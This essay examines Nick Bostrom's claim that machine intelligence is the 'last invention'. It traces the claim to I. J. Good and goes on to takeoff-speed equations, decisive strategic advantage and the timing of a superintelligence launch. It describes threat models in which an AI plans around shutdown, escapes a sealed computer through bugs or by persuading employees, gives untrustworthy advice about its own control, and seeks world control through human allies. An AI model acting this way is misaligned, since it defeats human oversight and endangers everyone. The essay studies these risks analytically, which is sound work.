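# Nick Bostrom on machine intelligence as the "last invention"

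## What does "the last invention" mean in Good and in Bostrom?

The "last invention" is the claim that if people built a machine more intelligent than themselves, they would never need to invent anything again, because the machine would be better than they are at designing things, including other machines. The mathematician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has restated it several times since 2003, and most people who know it heard it in his 2015 TED talk. Both the wording and the reasoning changed between Good's paper and that talk. Good also included the condition that people be able to control the machine, which substantially changes the claim.

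Good broke German codes alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and helped build and program one of the first electronic computers there. From 1967 he was a professor of statistics at Virginia Tech. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded and for many years directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied humanity's long-term prospects.

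### Good's argument and its condition

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. He finished the text in May 1964, according to the dating note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, and it came out the next year. The paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The journalist and filmmaker James Barrat traces this claim to the dangers Good saw around him, including the nuclear arms race. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat interprets Good as believing that only better thinking could get people out of trouble, and that machines would have to do that thinking.

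The argument itself takes up a few lines. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
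5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 goes a little beyond what the definition delivers. The definition guarantees a better designer than any human, whereas "even better machines" means machines better than the ultraintelligent one. Still, if humans managed to design the first one, a better designer should manage something better still, unless people happened to hit the ceiling at their first attempt. Step 4 asks for more, namely that each generation improve on its predecessor by enough to keep the process going. (Bostrom later tried to put the speed of that process into an equation.)

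The conclusion does not follow without the condition in step 5. People can do without further inventions of their own only if the machine's inventions serve them. If the machine invents brilliantly but for its own ends, people still lack whatever they lacked before, and they now also urgently need a way to defend themselves against it.

Good's condition is also peculiar because it relies on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to control it. Barrat infers that Good did not expect people to work this out alone. But they would then have to trust the machine's advice about how to restrain it before they had any restraint on it. The advice would be useful only if the machine were already docile enough to give it honestly, and in that case most of the problem would already be solved. A few years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected people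 to hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and to have no further need to work. He wrote that whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good did not always repeat the "provided" condition. In one line from the 1965 paper, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he wrote that someone would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people need make, "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion.'" By 1998 he had also lost confidence in the outcome. In a biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in the paper's opening line should read "extinction",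 because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### Bostrom's versions

Bostrom's term is *superintelligence*, which he defined in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can have a conversation with the scientific community. The exclusion matters for the "last invention" because science as a whole already out-invents every scientist, but people still need to invent, since they are the ones doing that science.

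The phrase arrives five years later. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, kept the definition almost unchanged and listed the ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. At the head of the list he put the statement that it "may be the last invention humans ever need to make". His reason was that it would be much better at research and development than any human, and "possibly better even than all humans taken together". It would therefore speed up progress in every other field. He named eight technologies it would be likely to produce:

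- very powerful computers
- weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power
- space travel, with probes that reproduce themselves
- an end to ageing and disease
- fine control of human mood and motivation
- uploading, that is, scanning a brain and running the same mind on a computer
- the revival of people frozen after death
- fully realistic virtual reality

Good's whole argument depended on self-improvement. He reasoned that the machine would set off an intelligence explosion, so people would need to invent nothing more. Bostrom reached the same conclusion because the machine would be better at research than people, and he listed self-improvement later as a separate point. He also said that a superintelligence might become unstoppably powerful, so its designers had to give it human-friendly motivations.

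Bostrom (2009), *Superintelligence*, is a short answer to the website Edge's question about what would change everything, and it shares its title with his later book. In it, Bostrom replaced "may be" with "would be". He argued that superintelligence would leave "biological man" with nothing more that he needed to invent, because it would "by definition" surpass what "we" can do as inventors. The claim is limited to biological humans, so uploaded people could go on inventing. Bostrom now made the claim whether the passage from human-level machines to superintelligence was abrupt or gradual, so it no longer depended on an intelligence explosion.

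"By definition" is too strong, however. The definition compares a superintelligence with the best individual brains, but human invention is the work of several billion people with laboratories. In 2003 Bostrom had said only that a superintelligence would "possibly" beat all of them together. To show that it would, he needs facts about machines, and he gives some in the Edge answer: an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, and people could easily copy an artificial mind, with each copy starting out with everything its predecessors knew. If that is right, one superintelligence would soon become a great many fast ones, which together would probably beat humanity as a whole. That conclusion depends on an argument about hardware, not on the definition.

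The definition also doesn't specify whom the machine would invent for. Bostrom ended his answer by calling it an open question whether the consequences would be good or bad, and the bad possibilities included existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future). He thought the outcome might depend on whether the designers succeeded in making the system human-friendly.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that Good was perhaps the first to state the essentials, and quoted the passage, including its condition. In the next sentence, he warned that an intelligence explosion would bring major existential risks, and that the prospect would deserve the utmost seriousness even if its probability were only moderately small. He criticized the pioneers of artificial intelligence because most of them expected machines to reach the human level soon but never asked what would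 happen after that. He hoped that by the time people could set off such an explosion, they would also know how to make it "survivable".

In the preface, Bostrom called superintelligence "probably the last challenge we will ever face", a line that Oxford Martin School (2014) quoted when it announced the book. He added "whether we succeed or fail", so this claim doesn't depend on the outcome, whereas the "last invention" claim holds only if people succeed. If they succeed, superintelligence deals with the later challenges; if they fail badly enough, nobody is left to face any.

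### The TED talk

Bostrom (2015) dropped most of the earlier hedges in his talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, telling the audience that "Machine intelligence is the last invention that humanity will ever need to make." He said machines would then be better at inventing than people, and would invent on "digital timescales".

Bostrom described the result as "a telescoping of the future", in which a long period of progress is compressed into a short one. He said a superintelligence could develop technologies that people might have developed given thousands of years, "and possibly quite rapidly". His examples were cures for ageing, the colonisation of space, microscopic robots that build copies of themselves, and the uploading of minds. These all sound like science fiction but are consistent with the laws of physics. He did not include the weapons that were on his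 earlier lists.

Bostrom expected machines to compress centuries of invention into a much shorter time because computers are so much faster than brains. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Nerve signals travel at 100 metres a second at most, while signals in a computer can travel at the speed of light. With the millionfold speed advantage he gave in 2009, a thousand years of thinking would take about nine hours. However, faster components do not guarantee equally fast thought, and thinking is only one part of inventing.

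Bostrom's sentence about the "last invention" comes at 7:34 in Amara's timed transcript of the sixteen-and-a-half-minute talk. It has no condition attached, so anyone who reads it alone, as readers of TED's summary do, could easily take it for a promise. TED's profile of Bostrom also confuses the history by crediting his book with the line "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Those are Good's words, which Bostrom quotes with attribution, and the profile cuts them off just before Good's condition, which begins with "provided".

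Nearly all of the talk after that point, though, is about what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers want or would approve of. He argued that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular goals. A weak system told to make people smile would do something amusing, but a superintelligent one might find that putting electrodes in everybody's facial muscles works better. Bostrom called such cases cartoons, and took from them the lesson that anyone who builds a powerful system to pursue a goal should make sure the goal includes everything they care about. Switching the machine off might fail, because an intelligent adversary anticipates threats and plans around them. Locking it inside a sealed computer might also fail, since even human hackers often find bugs or talk employees into handing over passwords. In his view, a superintelligence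 has to be safe even after it escapes, which requires it to share human values.

Good expected the machine to explain how to control it, whereas Bostrom wanted people to work out a solution in advance, since someone might learn to build a superintelligence without having learned to make it safe. He conceded that some parts of the solution may have to wait until the builders know the machine's design, but said that solving more beforehand improves the odds. Bostrom's order is sounder because, as already explained, a machine's advice on its own control is worth having only if the machine is already on our side.

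The difference is smaller than it looks, because Bostrom also meant to rely on the machine's intelligence. He thought listing everything people value would be "beyond hopeless", so the machine would have to learn their values for itself. But its makers would have to build in the motivation to act on those values from the start. Good had said much the same in 1959.

### From "better" to "not needed"

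Grant the condition, and suppose the machine is on our side. Does it follow that human invention is over? Not in the sense that it stops. Good and Bostrom both wrote "need", and people do plenty of things they have no need to do. A superintelligence could be the last invention anybody needed and still have a million human inventions after it, made for pleasure or out of pride. (What such a life would be worth is a subject of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*.)

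The step from "better at inventing" to "not needed" is more doubtful. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still has a use for the secretary, because typing would take time away from operating. Similarly, a better inventor makes a worse one unnecessary only if it has time for everything. Bostrom answered this in his 2003 paper by saying that an extra copy of an artificial mind costs next to nothing, "hardware aside". But chips and electricity cost money, and as long as they are scarce, a human inventor may still have something to add.

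Some parts of invention would not obviously go faster with more intelligence. Suppose a human team would need five years to design a drug meant to slow ageing and twelve years to test it, because the only sure way to learn whether it keeps sixty-year-olds healthy into their seventies is to wait. If a superintelligence designed the drug in a day, the design stage would be about 1,800 times faster, but the whole project would still take twelve years instead of seventeen, which is only about 1.4 times faster.

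It does less to weaken the "last invention" claim itself, because nobody needs a human inventor during those twelve years. The trial needs volunteers, nurses and someone with the authority to say that the risk is acceptable. The economist Patrick Francois argues more generally that even if machines were better at every task, humans would still have an important role in managing them, which he treats as almost political work. He begins with the question of who owns the machines. New rules for ownership, or for who gets the drug first, are also inventions in a loose sense, and people might well insist on making those themselves.

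Bostrom could reply that a superintelligence would surpass people in wisdom and social skill as well as in chemistry, so it would be better at drafting the rules, even if people kept the right to vote on them. He could also say, about the twelve years, that it need not test drugs the way we do. It might find a chemical marker in the blood that shows within months whether a treatment is working, or try thousands of compounds at once on an accurate simulation of the body. This is a good reply, but someone would have to check the marker and the simulation against real bodies before relying on them. For ageing, that means waiting again, unless the records of past patients already contain enough to check them by. Mathematical theorems don't need such trials, so the future may telescope much further in some fields than in others.

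## How fast would human-level AI become superintelligence?

Researchers can often test a change to an AI system within days, while a drug trial can take twelve years, so if progress speeds up anywhere, it should do so in AI research. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, a transition he calls the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

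The length of the takeoff matters because it affects how much people can do before it ends. Over decades, governments could pass laws and engineers could test safeguards. For a moderate takeoff, Bostrom imagines digital minds flooding the labour market within a few years while laid-off workers march in protest. In a fast one, nobody has time to do much. He admits that a slow takeoff has more historical precedent, since the Industrial Revolution took decades at least, the Agricultural Revolution took centuries, and nothing on that scale has ever happened in days. He still argues that a takeoff, if it comes, will probably be explosive.

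### Effort and recalcitrance

His argument starts from one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to it. Nobody can measure recalcitrance directly, only calculate it afterwards by dividing the effort by the progress, so the equation would hold whatever happened. People can use it to predict something only if they have a separate reason to expect recalcitrance to rise or fall, and Bostrom spends much of the chapter looking for such reasons.

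Bostrom thinks recalcitrance is high for most ways of raising intelligence without machines. Better food helps malnourished children a lot but hardly helps well-fed ones. Parents could select embryos for intelligence, but they would have to wait for the children to grow up. He thinks recalcitrance could well be low for a machine that has just reached the human level.

Bostrom suggests that a single missing idea may be holding back human-level AI. If everything else is ready when someone finds it, the machine could jump from below human level to far above it. Something similar could happen inside a program that has both a set of specialised techniques and a general reasoner, and uses whichever gives the better answer. While the reasoner is weaker, improving it has no visible effect. Once it overtakes the specialised techniques, the whole program improves at the reasoner's pace. Bostrom also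 borrows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that a village idiot and Einstein seem far apart to people but are almost at the same point on a scale that includes mice and all possible machines. A machine might therefore pass both in quick succession.

Then there are resources that nobody has used yet, which Bostrom calls overhangs. A program that understood text as well as a ten-year-old, but read at a computer's speed, could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A program that ran on one PC could have thousands of times as much computing power for a million dollars. (He concedes that a program already running on a supercomputer would cost far more to scale up.)

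The effort that goes into improving the machine should grow as well. Early in the takeoff, most of it comes from people, who put in more money and longer hours when a project looks promising. Later, the machine may become capable enough to supply most of the effort itself. Bostrom calls this point the crossover. Beyond it, each gain in intelligence also adds to the effort that produces the next gain.

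Many things improve themselves a little without coming near a crossover. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, gave the example of Google. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, its staff would also find things faster. They might spend only 0.5% of their working day searching, so they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast.

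### The numbers in Box 4

In Box 4 of the chapter, Bostrom works through two examples using the equation dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. In one, R stays at a constant k, and the machine supplies all the effort in proportion to its intelligence, so O = I. This gives dI/dt = I/k, which has the solution I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level of intelligence. The growth is exponential, like compound interest, and how fast it is depends on k.

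His other example is more dramatic. Suppose outsiders supply a constant effort c, and the machine's capability still doubles every 18 months, which Bostrom takes as roughly the historical pace of chips and software combined. The same effort is then producing larger and larger gains, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I, and dI/dt = cI. Now let the machine add its own effort, I, while recalcitrance goes on falling in the same way:

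dI/dt = (c + I)I

At the crossover I = c, so the total effort is twice what the outsiders supply. Counting time from there, the solution is

ct = ln(2I/(c + I))

and the old 18-month doubling time fixes c at (ln 2)/18 per month. Setting I = 2c shows that the next doubling takes 7.5 months. The ones after it take 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. A thousandfold gain takes 17.97 months (Bostrom gives 17.9), and the stretch from a hundredfold to a thousandfold takes only about the last week of that. At 18 months the formula gives infinite intelligence. Bostrom knows that no machine can get there, and says recalcitrance would stop following this curve near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

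By Bostrom's definitions this is a moderate takeoff, since it lasts a year and a half from the crossover. He would need a much shorter doubling time at the start, or a large overhang, to get a takeoff that lasts days.

The explosion also depends on recalcitrance continuing to fall. If it instead rises as a power of intelligence, R = kI^a with a > 0, and the machine again supplies all the effort, then dI/dt = I^(1−a)/k. Growth is then slower than exponential, and each doubling takes 2^a times as long as the one before. The table compares four curves that exclude outside effort and whose first doubling takes 7.5 months.

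| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | Kind of growth | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/I | infinite at a finite date | 15 months |
| stays constant | exponential | 6 years |
| rises as the square root of I | quadratic | 46 years |
| rises in proportion to I | linear | about 620 years |

The longest time is about 500 times the shortest, and the chapter does not establish which row is right. Bostrom wrote that the shape of the recalcitrance curve is "not yet well characterized", and his conclusion in the book is accordingly more cautious than his earlier ones. In 2003 he thought the step from human level to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and in 2009 he mentioned weeks or even hours. In 2014 he wrote that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely but that he could not exclude a slow one, and the equation does not support a much stronger conclusion.

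### Objections to a fast takeoff

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), an essay for the effective altruism community, argues that Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance are circular because each shows only that the takeoff would be fast if some crucial part of it were fast. For example, a machine's ability to absorb a library in weeks does not shorten the years people need to invent that machine. The essay also calls it implausible that developers would leave cheap computing power unused for years and then add it all just as their system was about to become superhuman.

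Events have supported the critics' argument about reading. Members of Grace's group asked why a machine would learn to read so well without reading most of the internet along the way. Language models did read much of the internet while they were still far below the human level at most tasks. A model that reaches that level now will therefore not have a large store of unread text to learn from, which mostly removes one of Bostrom's routes to a sudden jump. The charge of circularity doesn't apply to Box 4, however, because a machine that does research can speed up research whether or not any overhang is left.

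In *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay quoted by a commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued more broadly that worse versions of a technology usually come before good ones. The atomic bomb is the best exception, but there were special physical reasons for that jump, such as the minimum size of a chain reaction. If AI follows the usual pattern, machines that speed up research somewhat will arrive before machines that speed it up enormously. Even what Christiano calls a "slow" takeoff would still be quick. He defines it as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Bostrom would call many such takeoffs moderate.

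The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could suddenly improve intelligence. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes him as saying that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". The way modern AI learns weakens this objection. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, traces most of modern AI's ability to one process, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. An improvement to that process can help with law, chemistry and programming at once. But Hanson may still be right that such improvements come from many people in many places.

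Brundage also reports that Grace questioned how much extra effort helps, because she found surprisingly little evidence that more funding makes a technology progress faster. But her data came from renewable energy, and the cost of reading a human genome collapsed after governments put money into sequencing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also quoted by Brundage, suggested that AI might one day run into exponentially growing complexity, which could also explain why whales aren't superintelligent despite their large brains. In the equation, recalcitrance would then rise very steeply. Bengio said this was a guess, and that nobody knew enough to do more than guess.

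In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues, with firmer evidence, that good ideas get harder to find. The chip industry needed about eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s to keep the number of transistors on a chip growing at its usual rate.

Recalcitrance, as Bostrom defines it, fell over the same period. Research effort grew eighteenfold, but the number of transistors grew about two-million-fold, so each unit of effort was adding far more transistors per year. If chips had designed chips, and doubling the transistors had doubled the design work they could do, effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty of improving chips. So an intelligence explosion could happen even if ideas get harder to find. That depends on whether a machine that is twice as capable does twice as much useful research, which the history of chips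 doesn't show.

### Evidence from 2026

AI companies now have some evidence on this question, because AI does a good part of their research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent several months investigating how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. According to Cotra's summary, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the capabilities of Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and automation by AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public version of the report. That version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative.

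Cotra then estimates how much extra research labour a doubled pace requires:

1. A model's capability depends on its algorithms and on the computing power that goes into training it. If better software alone doubled the overall pace, the algorithms must have been improving more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times.
2. Better algorithms take both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour grows, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up. Allowing for a speed-up of two to three times, that means four to nine times as much labour.
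3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

The tenfold figure was calculated rather than measured. It is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In July, METR (2026) listed earlier self-reports of about fourfold and twofold gains, and noted that both came with strong warnings. Output is also an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, but Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, inferred from this only that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

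If Cotra is right, machines account for nine-tenths of the research labour at Anthropic, which suggests that the company has passed the crossover. But the machines' share might be worth much less without the people who choose the problems and check the results, and other companies still make the chips. Bostrom's formula adds up the efforts of the system, the project and the rest of the world, whereas Cotra's model multiplies labour by computing power, so the progress can't be divided into a share from each. In any case, machines began speeding up their own improvement before any of them could match people at everything, much as Christiano expected.

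Writing for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2026) separates effort from recalcitrance more carefully in *Updates from METR report*. He divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Only the last link concerns recalcitrance. METR's findings made him much more confident that AI supplies a lot of labour, but only slightly more confident that labour can make up for scarce computing power and that effort still pays off well. He concluded that an intelligence explosion had become more likely but that it "could still go either way".

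Scarce computing power could also slow the loop because some new algorithms help only in very large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this counts against an explosion driven by software alone, but he expects the effect to be small because of how he thinks companies measure their progress.

Anthropic's doubled pace may be a one-time speed-up from training models to reason at length before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models had a similar one-time speed-up a year earlier, in 2024, when the company began training them this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this some support. It found that three of the four measures it examined had accelerated, and that reasoning models were the cause. A new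 training method produces a burst of progress, but not the self-reinforcing progress that Box 4 requires.

OpenAI's own figures show a sharper break. They are for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the training that turns it into an assistant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

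This measures progress, the left-hand side of Bostrom's equation, so by itself it can't show whether effort rose or recalcitrance fell. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the break could have happened without much contribution from AIs doing research or from a feedback loop. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research and a stock of spare computing power in a few months. That would be an example of Bostrom's overhang, which can be used only once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the break is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that the sample of text was small.

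Loss also doesn't measure everything that makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and raised the same limitation.

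The speed of a takeoff also depends on whether the gains come from better algorithms or from bigger computers, because a company can copy a better algorithm in minutes, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, as Cotra's estimate allows, so more machine researchers may only mean a longer queue for experiments. To measure the recalcitrance, somebody would have to compare the gains from better algorithms with the labour and computing power spent on finding them. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish data that would help settle the question.

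## Would the first superintelligence decide the future, and how long should its builders wait?

The speed of the takeoff affects how many projects go through it at once. If it takes days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second starts, but if it takes decades, many projects could advance together without any getting far ahead. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the first project to finish could turn its lead into lasting control of the world. If it could, nobody would get a second try, so Good's condition about control would have to hold for that one machine.

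### How a lead could become permanent

Bostrom calls a lead in technology and other resources a *decisive strategic advantage* if it is large enough to allow complete world domination. A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making agency at the global level. Katja Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), add that this agency must be strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. The agency could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a machine, so a singleton may be good or bad. A country with a decisive strategic advantage might decline to use it, and countries could form a singleton by treaty even if none of them had such an advantage.

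To see how long leads usually last, Bostrom looked at six technologies that governments raced to build.

| Technology | Months between the first country and the second |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

Bostrom inferred that the leading AI project would probably be a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. If takeoff lasted hours, days or weeks, the leader would finish before the next project started. If it lasted many years, several projects would probably take off together and none would get an overwhelming advantage. With a moderate takeoff, either could happen.

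Bostrom gives an example of a moderate takeoff with two projects, one of which starts six months before the other. Each takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, the point after which the system makes most of its own improvements. Each then takes three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The first project gets there in month 12, while its rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom thinks a lead of this size could give the first project enough time to stop its competitors and establish a singleton.

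The leader in this example reaches superintelligence before its rival reaches the crossover if its lead is longer than the three months between its own crossover and superintelligence. The first nine months make no difference, because both projects have to go through them. Five of the six leads in the table were longer than three months. If going from crossover to superintelligence took four years, only two would be long enough.

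### Why a lead might not be enough

In a contribution to Grace's notes, Christiano objected that new technologies usually spread, because a small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world and usually gains more by selling its technology than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. But a company with a hundred times that budget would need only a hundredfold increase, so this objection weakens as AI companies grow.

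A member of the group replied that the team wouldn't need to match the world economy, because it could steal what others produced or concentrate on overpowering their armies. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company was to seize theirs.

Bostrom also expected governments to step in. He thought they could easily monitor a large project but might miss a small secret one, or fail to recognise the danger. Failing to recognise it now looks unlikely, at least in the United States. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a long paper by the research organisation RAND on how the country could secure a geopolitical advantage on the way to superintelligence. Intervention makes a company less likely to end up in control of the world, but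 it doesn't prevent a singleton, because a government that takes over the leading project also gains its lead.

Rivals could try to copy the leader, but Bostrom argued that even a rival that watched the leader closely might need months to change its approach. One reader asked why it couldn't just run the leader's code. It could, if it had stolen the code, had suitable computers and accepted in time that its own approach was losing. After the crossover, though, a stolen copy would soon be out of date. Bostrom also expected a machine to have less trouble with disloyalty than a human organisation, whose employees can leave or sell its secrets.

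AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the idea that gradual progress must keep competitors level. A leading project could use everyone else's published inventions while keeping its own secret, and so extend its lead. Grace, however, points out that AI systems could together be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage. Copies of the same system might work for thousands of owners with no common plan.

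People with a decisive advantage might also choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it didn't use them to take over the world. It proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. Grace's readers disagreed about whether the United States could have succeeded if it had tried. One of them noted that the Soviet Union had recovered after Germany took much of its territory and destroyed most of its industry.

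Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be less likely than a human group to hold back. A government would probably refuse a gamble with an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, since it already has a lot to lose. A machine that wanted as many resources as possible might accept, because the galaxy's resources would be worth far more to it than what it has now. But this depends on its goals, and a machine that cared about human consent would have a reason to refuse.

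The machine might not need an army of its own. A few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with the help of local rebels and European diseases. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in the same discussion that an AI could find allies too, for example by advising one side in a human war and ending up in charge afterward.

### The race in late 2026

No project has anything like a decisive strategic advantage today. Several companies have models of roughly equal ability, and the best downloadable models are some months behind. Bostrom wrote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was "a small number of months".

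How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast both projects are improving. Suppose one project is three months ahead of its rival. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every month, it is eight times as capable, and if every week, about 8,000 times. At the faster rates, three months may be long enough for the leader to stop the rival from catching up.

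Researchers disagree about whether growth will become that steep. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. Even Erdil's figure is too high for anyone to assume that today's close race will stay close.

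### What waiting costs

If the first superintelligence might decide the future, its builders have a strong reason to solve the control problem before they build it, however long that takes. But people will die during the wait, as Bostrom pointed out in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, another set of notes from Grace's group, summarizes his point as "The person affecting perspective favors speed".

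The person-affecting perspective counts only the interests of people who already exist. Almost all of them will die within a century unless a new technology saves them, so they have a reason to take risks to get it. The impersonal perspective also counts everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom took that perspective in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, and showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

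In 2026 he worked out the person-affecting case in numbers. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy when

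(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x has to be below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% also assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. When Bostrom later discounts future years at 3% a year, his formula gives a limit of about 44%.

The builders don't have to choose between launching now and never launching, because they can wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of the launch by enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's solution implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

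(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table shows this limit, and how long the builders should wait if they start from a risk of 20%, 50% or 95%.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch when the risk is down to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
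| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years where this table has 31, but that doesn't agree with his formula.)

Most of the waits are short, either because safety improves quickly and the builders soon have a fairly safe system, or because it improves so slowly that waiting would hardly help. In the second case, under the model, the builders should launch a very dangerous system. If researchers can cut the risk by only 10% a year, the model implies that people should accept a 19% chance that everyone dies.

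Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) considers a similar choice for humanity as a whole and finds that a risk of a few percent could be rational to take. One reason this is lower than in Bostrom's model is that an individual in his model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while humanity's yearly chance of extinction is presumably much smaller, so humanity can wait longer. Binder also warns that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks.

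Bostrom adds several complications without changing the overall result much. In one version, he discounts the future at 3% and assumes that life after the launch is twice as good and that people are reluctant to gamble with the years they already expect. Starting from a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the builders should wait 8.4 years instead of 9.4, which leaves a risk of about 21% at launch.

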